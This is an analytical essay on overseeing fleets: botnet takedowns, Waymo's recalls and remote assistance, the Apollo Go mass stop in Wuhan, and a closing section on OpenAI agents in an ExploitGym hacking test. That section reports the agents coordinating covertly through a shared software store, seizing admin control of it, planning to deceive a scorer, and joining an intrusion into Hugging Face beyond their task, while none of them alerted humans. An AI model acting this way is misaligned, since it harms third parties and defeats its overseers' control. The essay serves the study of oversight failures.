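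Peer-to-peer botnets can still be stopped. Rossow and colleagues found every network they studied open to at least one kind of attack, and the two they rated hardest have since fallen. A long life is also poor evidence of a strong design. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived botnets in their study and among the easier ones to sinkhole. GameOver Zeus was much harder to sinkhole, but criminals used it to steal over $100 million and it lasted less than three years. Sality's known takings were tiny by comparison, and it may have survived so long partly because stopping it was less urgent.

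The successes are also limited as evidence. Sality's operator could not patch its protocol, but an operator with a working update channel can respond to each failed attack, as GameOver Zeus's did. Both operations also depended on machines that accepted unknown computers as peers. The owner of a robot fleet can keep outsiders' computers from joining by giving every robot a signed certificate before deployment, as in the SEDA attestation scheme. Police would then probably have to obtain the owner's keys to stop the fleet against the owner's will.

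## Waymo's driving software, copied into every car

Each car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries a complete copy of the same driving policy and drives by it without orders from a centre. Waymo owns all the cars and can replace the software in every one, whereas police never had that kind of access to the machines Sality infected. The fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to nearly 4,500 by November.

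### Who does the driving

The onboard software steers, brakes and picks the lane. When it cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence, it can send a question to a person, which Waymo calls *remote assistance*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the remote agents answer specific questions but do not monitor the cars continuously, and that the software can use or reject their answers. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

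In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, one for every 43 cars. The fan-out formula from swarm research implies that an agent who takes 30 seconds to answer a request can serve 43 cars only if each car goes 21 minutes between requests. The 30-second figure is a guess, and some of the cars are always parked, but the arrangement clearly relies on cars seldom requesting help at the same time.

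Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, doubts that "advice" is the right word. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't operate the controls. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 supports his view. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The software could have rejected the agent's answer, but this didn't prevent the error,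 because it had sent the prompt when it was uncertain.

### How a fleet learns

The cars do not learn individually on the road. In *fleet learning*, the company gathers experience from all of them and uses it to build the next version of the shared policy:

1. The cars record what their sensors picked up and how the software responded, and send part of this to the company.
2. Engineers search the records for mistakes and unusual scenes, then retrain the neural networks or change the code around them.
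3. They test the new version in simulation, partly by replaying recorded scenes with variations, and then on roads.
4. The company installs the new version in some of the cars, then gradually in the rest.
5. Staff watch the cars for new mistakes, which become material for the next round.

A large fleet encounters rare faults much sooner than a single car does. If a fault appeared on average once in 2 million miles, one car driving 200 miles a day would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to encounter it. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would cover 600,000 miles a day and encounter it in about three days. These distances are realistic, since Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 190 miles a day each.

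Road tests before release can easily miss a fault like this, because testers would have to drive about 6 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A staged release can also miss it. If the first stage covers 150 cars, the fault will take 67 days on average to appear, and few companies would wait that long before moving to the next stage. Staged release is good at catching faults that appear every few thousand miles, but rarer ones are likely to reach the whole fleet.

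Every car runs a copy of the same software, so they all have the fault, and it comes to light within days. If the company then needs eight weeks to find the cause and update all 3,000 cars, the fault will appear about 17 times during those weeks.

### The school-bus recall of December 2025

American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and to remedy it. People call this a recall even when the remedy is a software update that requires no workshop visit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) follows one defect from the software release that caused it to the update meant to fix it.

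The software already had a feature that kept cars from holding up "priority vehicles" such as buses. The feature caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

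This kind of fault is hard to catch in an audit. The priority feature had been in use for a while, and a better prediction method sounds like an improvement. The danger came from combining the two, so an engineer who checked only the change would have had little reason to think of school buses.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company then decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December.

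Waymo took 12 days to install the update, and 56 days passed between the first known event and the update of the last car. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. The last citation dates from 14 November, while the company was still installing the update.

This was quick by the measure used so far, the time until every unit has the correction. In an ordinary recall, some owners never bring their cars in. Waymo could also tell exactly which software each car was running, because it owned them all. But the measure doesn't show whether the correction works, and cars kept passing school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

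In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. That does not prove the update failed, because the original fault was widespread for only about two months, the period after the update is much longer, and the fleet was driving more miles by then. Waymo also says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the inquiry. A fair comparison would need the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update.

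Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. The car in Austin in January had the update and stopped for the bus. It drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer, and no change to the priority feature could have prevented that.

### Restricting the cars before fixing them

Waymo can also change where and when its cars may drive, which is much faster than changing how they drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company used its maps and weather controls that same day to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

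The table lists the recalls in the order Waymo filed them.

| Filed | Fault | Cars | Restriction | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | None reported | Installed 5 to 17 November, before filing |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Same day | None at filing |
| July 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | After incidents in April and May | Installed 16 to 29 June, before filing |
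| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeways | None at filing |
| November 2026 | Poor response to officers directing traffic | 4,488 | None reported | Completed 6 November, before filing |

The construction-zone fault is an example of a correlated failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones on only three days. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Human drivers also make this mistake, but they differ in eyesight, habits and attention, so seven of them are unlikely to make it on the same day. Waymo's cars all had the same policy, so conditions that led one car to make the mistake were likely to lead others to make it too.

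Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, relaxed the restrictions once it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, and had to reimpose them in May. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and raised the priority of avoiding them relative to other freeway hazards.

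By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. This time Waymo filed a recall before it had a fix, and it was still working on one on 30 November. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways. The autumn incidents may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, but they show that the June update had not solved the wider problem of cars entering closed lanes.

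The other November recall followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Restrictions take effect much faster than corrections. The flood restriction reached every car within a day, while the two corrections with known start and end dates each took about two weeks to install, after weeks of engineering. Restrictions are also easier to check. Anyone can see whether a Waymo is on a freeway, for example, but it may take months to find out whether a correction has worked.

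### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at some of them the software first sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution the company had introduced when the service was young.

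California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo what had gone wrong. In its reply, Waymo (2026) says that the first signals failed at about noon and that the cars operated without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars waited at the intersections for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

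For a single car, waiting is the safe choice, because a short delay does less harm than pulling out in front of a truck. But the delay is short only if somebody answers promptly, which depends on how many other cars are waiting for answers. In this case, hundreds of cars with the same policy reached the same kind of signal in the same few hours, and all needed answers from the same group of people.

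Suppose again that an answer takes 30 seconds, but that in a blackout each car has a new question three minutes after the last answer. By the fan-out formula, one agent can then serve seven cars instead of 43, and 70 agents can serve 490. In the eleven hours from noon, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, though not all at once. The three-minute interval is invented, but it illustrates how a staff large enough for 3,000 cars on an ordinary day could be too small for several hundred that need help for the same reason.

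Each car had its own copy of the policy, but the cars still failed together because every copy sent its doubtful cases to the same centre. The confirmation check also has the main drawback of a lease, since a car that gets no reply from the centre stays where it is. A car waiting in an intersection can block the cars behind it, including other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

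Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during those eleven hours, using the state's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most about 60 cases in which someone had to fetch the car. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic and in jams caused by the blackout, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals for that long. It leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

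The city's complaints were mainly about emergencies. San Francisco's transport planning agency, SFCTA, wrote in its account of a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one at the PG&E substation. At 5:46 pm, nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo about a car in front of a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

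Officials also struggled to reach the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. Futurism reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said at the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for stalled robotaxis. Waymo apologised for the disruption. It told the state it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand.

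Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer questions. Staff also now get an automatic alert when questions about dead signals surge. The alert would probably have helped on 20 December, when the suspension came almost an hour after the surge.

Marking regions shifts some of the risk to the cars' own policy, because the cars send fewer requests. A mistake in how that policy crosses dark intersections would then go unchecked across the whole district. Someone also has to mark the right area in time. KQED reports that members of the city's Board of Supervisors doubted that Waymo's promises were enough.

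### What the state can order

A regulator can use its legal power over the cars' owner to stop them without breaking into them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

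According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV's order covered only California, where safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides once in 2026, but Waymo stopped freeway driving in every market. This made sense because the cars in Phoenix and Miami run the same driving software. Waymo's cars continued to drive on city streets. The DMV's order was easier to target than the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for all users, because Waymo's maps already distinguish freeways from other roads.

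A permit is less useful in an emergency that lasts an hour. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, took effect in July 2026 and gives officials on the ground some powers. Police can send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. The company must staff an emergency telephone line at all times and equip each car so that officials nearby can speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also close an area to the company's cars by electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct the fleet to leave or avoid that area.

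The message goes to the company, not to the cars, so its effect depends on the company's systems. Waymo already had a hotline on the night of the blackout, but the surge in requests that delayed answers to its cars also delayed answers to emergency dispatchers. The company could miss a two-minute deadline for the same reason unless it handles these messages separately. A car without a connection would not receive the instruction.

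Regulators also depend on the company for information. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), neither Waymo nor its rival Cruise disclosed in August 2023 how often its cars stopped unexpectedly, though the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. In January 2026 Waymo claimed that its figures for the blackout were confidential. It released them three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such figures secret in future.

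A crash involving Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, shows how much can depend on the owner's candour. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Every Cruise car had the same rule for pulling over after a collision. Doing so is normally safe, but the software had misclassified this collision.

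The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials video of the impact without the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how they respond after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise updated the software easily but never regained its position in San Francisco.

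### Fewer injuries on average

Waymo's crash record is a strong argument against stopping the whole fleet whenever a fault appears. Waymo says in a filing with the Public Utilities Commission that its cars have fewer crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags than comparable human drivers. Rivers cites a company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

Waymo made these calculations itself, and they depend on choosing a fair group of human drivers for comparison. They also don't measure the failures described here. A delayed ambulance does not count as a crash, and an average over all roads is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes. A fleet that blocks a district's streets one evening a year could still have an excellent record per mile.

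If the company is roughly right, however, taking every car off the road would cause injuries too, because some passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. A limit on one kind of road or one kind of weather avoids many of those injuries, if the overseer knows where the fault occurs. The DMV did not have that option in the Cruise case, because a car can hit a pedestrian on almost any street.

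## The Apollo Go robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited for answers from overloaded staff. Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. They apparently stopped because they had lost contact with their operator's computers.

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Cars had stopped on the second and third ring roads and other main roads. Some were in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated sections, with their hazard lights flashing.

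*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (ifeng, 2026), written a hundred days after the outage, puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100. A traffic officer put it at 100 or more in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Neither figure comes from Baidu's records. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so roughly a tenth of its Wuhan fleet stopped.

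One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. Lu could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

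Another passenger had less trouble. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes someone whose car stopped just after setting off. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and left.

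In other cars the SOS buttons failed and the customer service lines were busy, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Early callers may have got through before the lines filled up. TechNode also reports several rear-end collisions, though police said nobody was injured. Police and company staff went from car to car to get passengers out, then towed the cars away. They had freed the last passengers by the early hours of 1 April.

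### Why the cars stopped

Wuhan's police gave a preliminary cause, a "system failure", and said that the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. The automated message in Lu's car and the agent who answered the SOS call also suggested a network problem. By July, ifeng was stating as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that stopped them where they were.

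The cars most likely stopped because they lost contact, but a complete loss doesn't fit all the evidence. At least one car could still carry a voice call, although the call may have used a separate connection. About nine-tenths of the fleet is not known to have stopped. Some of those cars were probably parked or charging. Others may have kept driving because the fault affected only one group of servers, one mobile network or one version of the software. Each of these faults would need a different repair. For example, connecting every car to a second mobile network would help if one operator had an outage, but not if Baidu's data centre failed.

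On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation in an official notice. FintecDaily's article of 5 September mentions no such notice and says that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Outsiders therefore know much less about this failure than about the school-bus fault that Waymo had to describe in a public recall report. More data from the cars would only partly fill the gap, because a car's recorder can show when the connection was lost, but the reason may be recorded only in the operator's logs.

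The company had some warning that its cars could fail together. FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's streets in July 2024 and that a map fault interrupted the service the following month.

### Stop, pull over or drive on

A *minimal risk condition* is the state an automated car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Engineers have to choose which state that is, and the choice depends on what the car can still do. A car that has lost contact with its operator has three main options.

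| Option | What the car needs on board | Cost on an elevated road |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in its lane | Brakes, hazard lights and enough sensing to slow down safely | Other traffic has to avoid the car, and passengers cannot safely walk away |
| Pull over or take the next exit | Sensors that cover the sides and rear, a stored map and software that can change lanes | The car drives unsupervised for a few minutes, and there may be no hard shoulder |
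| Finish the trip | The ability to handle every situation on the route without remote help | Nobody can stop or correct the car until it arrives |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, so it is a sensible last resort for a car that has lost its sensors or its main computer. It is a poor choice for a car that has lost only its connection and whose sensors and steering still work. In an invented but realistic example, a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and the exits are two kilometres apart. A car stopped in that lane for two hours would force about 2,400 drivers to brake or change lanes. Driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the same car could leave the road within three minutes.

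Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway, so it could still move. It may have regained its connection by then or received help from staff, so this doesn't prove that it could have left the road on its own at the start.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith wants the international definitions of automated driving to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. The definitions distinguish a Level 3 car, which may need a person to take over, from a Level 4 car, which must reach a safe state by itself. Smith says a car is arguably only Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not. He was writing about Waymo, but his argument applies equally to the cars in Wuhan.

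Pulling over can also be dangerous, as the 2023 Cruise crash showed. A car has to detect correctly what has gone wrong before it selects a manoeuvre.

Stopping as soon as contact is lost helps an overseer because no car keeps driving out of the operator's reach. The rule works like a lease with a very short term. Letting cars finish their trips would remove this guarantee. A compromise would be to give each car ten minutes to reach the nearest safe place and park, which would limit unsupervised driving while letting cars keep going through short interruptions.

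### From a local suspension to a national halt

On 1 April, Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan. TechNode and Wang reported within days that it was resuming, but later accounts contradict this. In July, ifeng reported that most of the cars were under covers in remote car parks.

The central government also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits nationwide. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for an investment site, dates the halt to 29 April. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and other agencies were involved, and that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. Gioino (2026), in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, says companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities.

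The halt was weaker than the local suspension because it restricted growth but, as reported, did not take existing cars off the road. It was also broader, since it applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, although their cars had not stopped in Wuhan. Including them was defensible while the cause was unclear, because their fleets might have had the same weakness. But without a published cause, competitors could not check their own systems for the fault, and the public could not judge whether the halt had lasted long enough.

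On 23 July, San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that permits were available again after a suspension of several months.

Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. FintecDaily reports that people in the city's economic development zone could order and complete rides, while some users in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car. These districts have lighter traffic and simpler roads than the centre, so another mass stop would do less harm there. The restart is therefore weak evidence that the company had fixed the original fault. On 18 August the service also updated its terms for passengers, which they accept by ordering a ride. The terms now list network failures and lost communication among the known risks.

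A draft revision of China's road traffic law would give the authorities more direct powers. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, summarises the version published in August. Officials could order a manufacturer to suspend the use of an automated driving system that presents a road safety risk. Police investigating a crash could obtain the car's data, and the manufacturer would have to cooperate. The legislature had not passed the revision by late November.

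### A standard for cars without help

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, addresses the Wuhan failure more directly. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Models that already have approval would have until 1 August 2028 to comply, according to Internet Info Agency's (2026) summary of the June draft.

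That draft required a Level 4 car to manage risk without relying on remote assistance to do the driving. According to ifeng, if the connection is unstable or remote help fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own systems. Operators can still offer remote assistance, but the car's safety must not depend on it. Regulators would also assess a model's minimal risk strategy before approving it.

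ChinaAET's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026) reports that the final standard keeps requirements for remote assistance at Level 4. The summary does not repeat the June wording on lost communication, which may have changed before the standard was issued.

A separate commentary, ifeng's *开车可以不系安全带了？* (2026), explains how a car should carry out the manoeuvre under the June draft. The car should slow down, change lanes if necessary and stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if the system has failed completely. The commentary describes a Level 3 car whose driver does not take over, but the same order of preference would have made sense in Wuhan.

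A car that can do this by itself needs more equipment and more testing. According to the same commentary, the draft requires a fallback for failed parts, such as radar and cameras that can take over if a laser sensor breaks. For some functions, it allows no more than ten failures in a billion hours, or one in 100 million. A thousand cars driving day and night would take about 11 years to reach 100 million hours.

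Makers therefore have to support such a claim mainly by argument. Suppose a car has two steering computers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million, which meets the limit. But if both computers run the same faulty program, they can fail together, and the backup adds almost no protection. An inspector has to check both that each computer works and that their failures are independent.

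Regulators will examine this reasoning in a *safety file*, which sets out the manufacturer's claims, arguments and evidence. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix specifies what the file must contain. Manufacturers must also manage safety throughout a car's life, including software updates and the parts they buy from suppliers. Xiong Lu, who heads Tongji University's automotive school, expects this to be hard for carmakers that buy some of their driving software from other companies. He says in CCTV News' *L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026) that they will have to build the safety process with those suppliers.

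The rule therefore makes it less likely that a lost connection will leave cars standing in fast lanes, but regulators must also certify that each car can detect the loss, find a safe place and get there without help. A mistake in the software that does this could cause another correlated failure.

A fleet can also pass a test designed for single cars and cause trouble as a group. Xiong says that the accident rate expected under the standard is roughly that of ordinary cars, about one per 10,000 hours of driving. At that rate, a thousand cars that each drive 12 hours a day would be allowed about 438 accidents a year. A hundred cars stopping on one evening would account for less than a quarter of that total, even if every stop counted as an accident. One car can safely leave by the nearest exit, but a hundred cars heading for a few exits could block them.

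Cities will therefore still need plans for a mass stop. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews. Shanghai has adopted part of such a plan. Under rules in force since 30 October, companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars must get staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. They also need at least one remote safety officer for every three cars, far more than Waymo's one agent for every 43.

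Remote officers cannot help a car that has lost its connection, but a crew on the road can. The 15-minute limit is realistic for a single breakdown but harder to meet when many cars stop at once. If a crew needs 20 minutes to reach each car and free its passengers, 20 crews would take 100 minutes to deal with a hundred cars, which is not much less than the longest wait in Wuhan.

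## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone

The cars in Wuhan apparently stopped because they lost contact with their operator, but in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI continued a hacking campaign for days while under their operator's full technical control. OpenAI held the models' weights, ran every instance and kept the records. The company still took almost eleven days to notice that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, were working together. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

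### Separate tests with one thing in common

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company was testing the public model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

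Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. But the sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents could install software. The store did not keep agents apart, so they could see traces of one another and leave text for others to find.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents also had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

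### How a message board acquired coordinators

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the store. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

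The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and could have submitted them and passed. But they had found the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read each agent's *transcript*, the record of its reasoning and actions, to check how it had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, but this one misreading led to a correlated failure in which hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive it. The intrusion grew out of that work, because the agents expected to find clues about the scoring in Hugging Face's private files.

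About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the first and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of the name. The first agent handed over its notes. PHASEONE[big] then divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed on parts of the work. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, falling from near 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

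Nobody designed this role. PHASEONE[big] seems to have acquired it because it had detailed notes and the budget to act on them. It had much less control than a central controller would, since other agents sent nine-tenths of the assignments, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. An agent called JAN183411 became an important coordinator in that attack after being the first to run its own commands on the company's servers, so stopping PHASEONE[big] would probably not have stopped the attack. The robot swarms with a replaceable "brain" pose a similar problem, but their designers can build in a way to send orders to whichever robot holds the role.

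The agents also developed rules for working together, such as posting "HOLD" to make others wait or "VETO" to block a plan. These sometimes worked. When one agent asked the board whether it could use an account it had found to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and then went ahead.

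On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with secret keys. At least 19 of them posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, whereas in a botnet it shows that an order comes from the operator. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

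Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them went on to write, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

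Training had made this cooperation more likely. OpenAI had taught its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. After the incident, it reviewed past training and found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels and been rewarded for it. During one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

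### Eleven days to notice, hours to begin stopping

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

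A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it without the old messages and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not yet recognise that the message board existed or how much communication between agents mattered. The next day, agents found a different way to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

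*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could be released on time.

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI noticed it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were inactive by then or soon after. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs but does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police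 before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An alert on 19 July about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems ended the July tests. The table shows separately how long OpenAI took to notice the problem and how long it took to stop it. Clock times are in UTC.

| Step | From | To | Time taken |
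|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the July activity | First message in the rebuilt store, 8 July, 16:01 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 10 days 20 hours |
| Begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | Alert | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Block all new ExploitGym runs | Alert | By 20 July | At most a day and a half |
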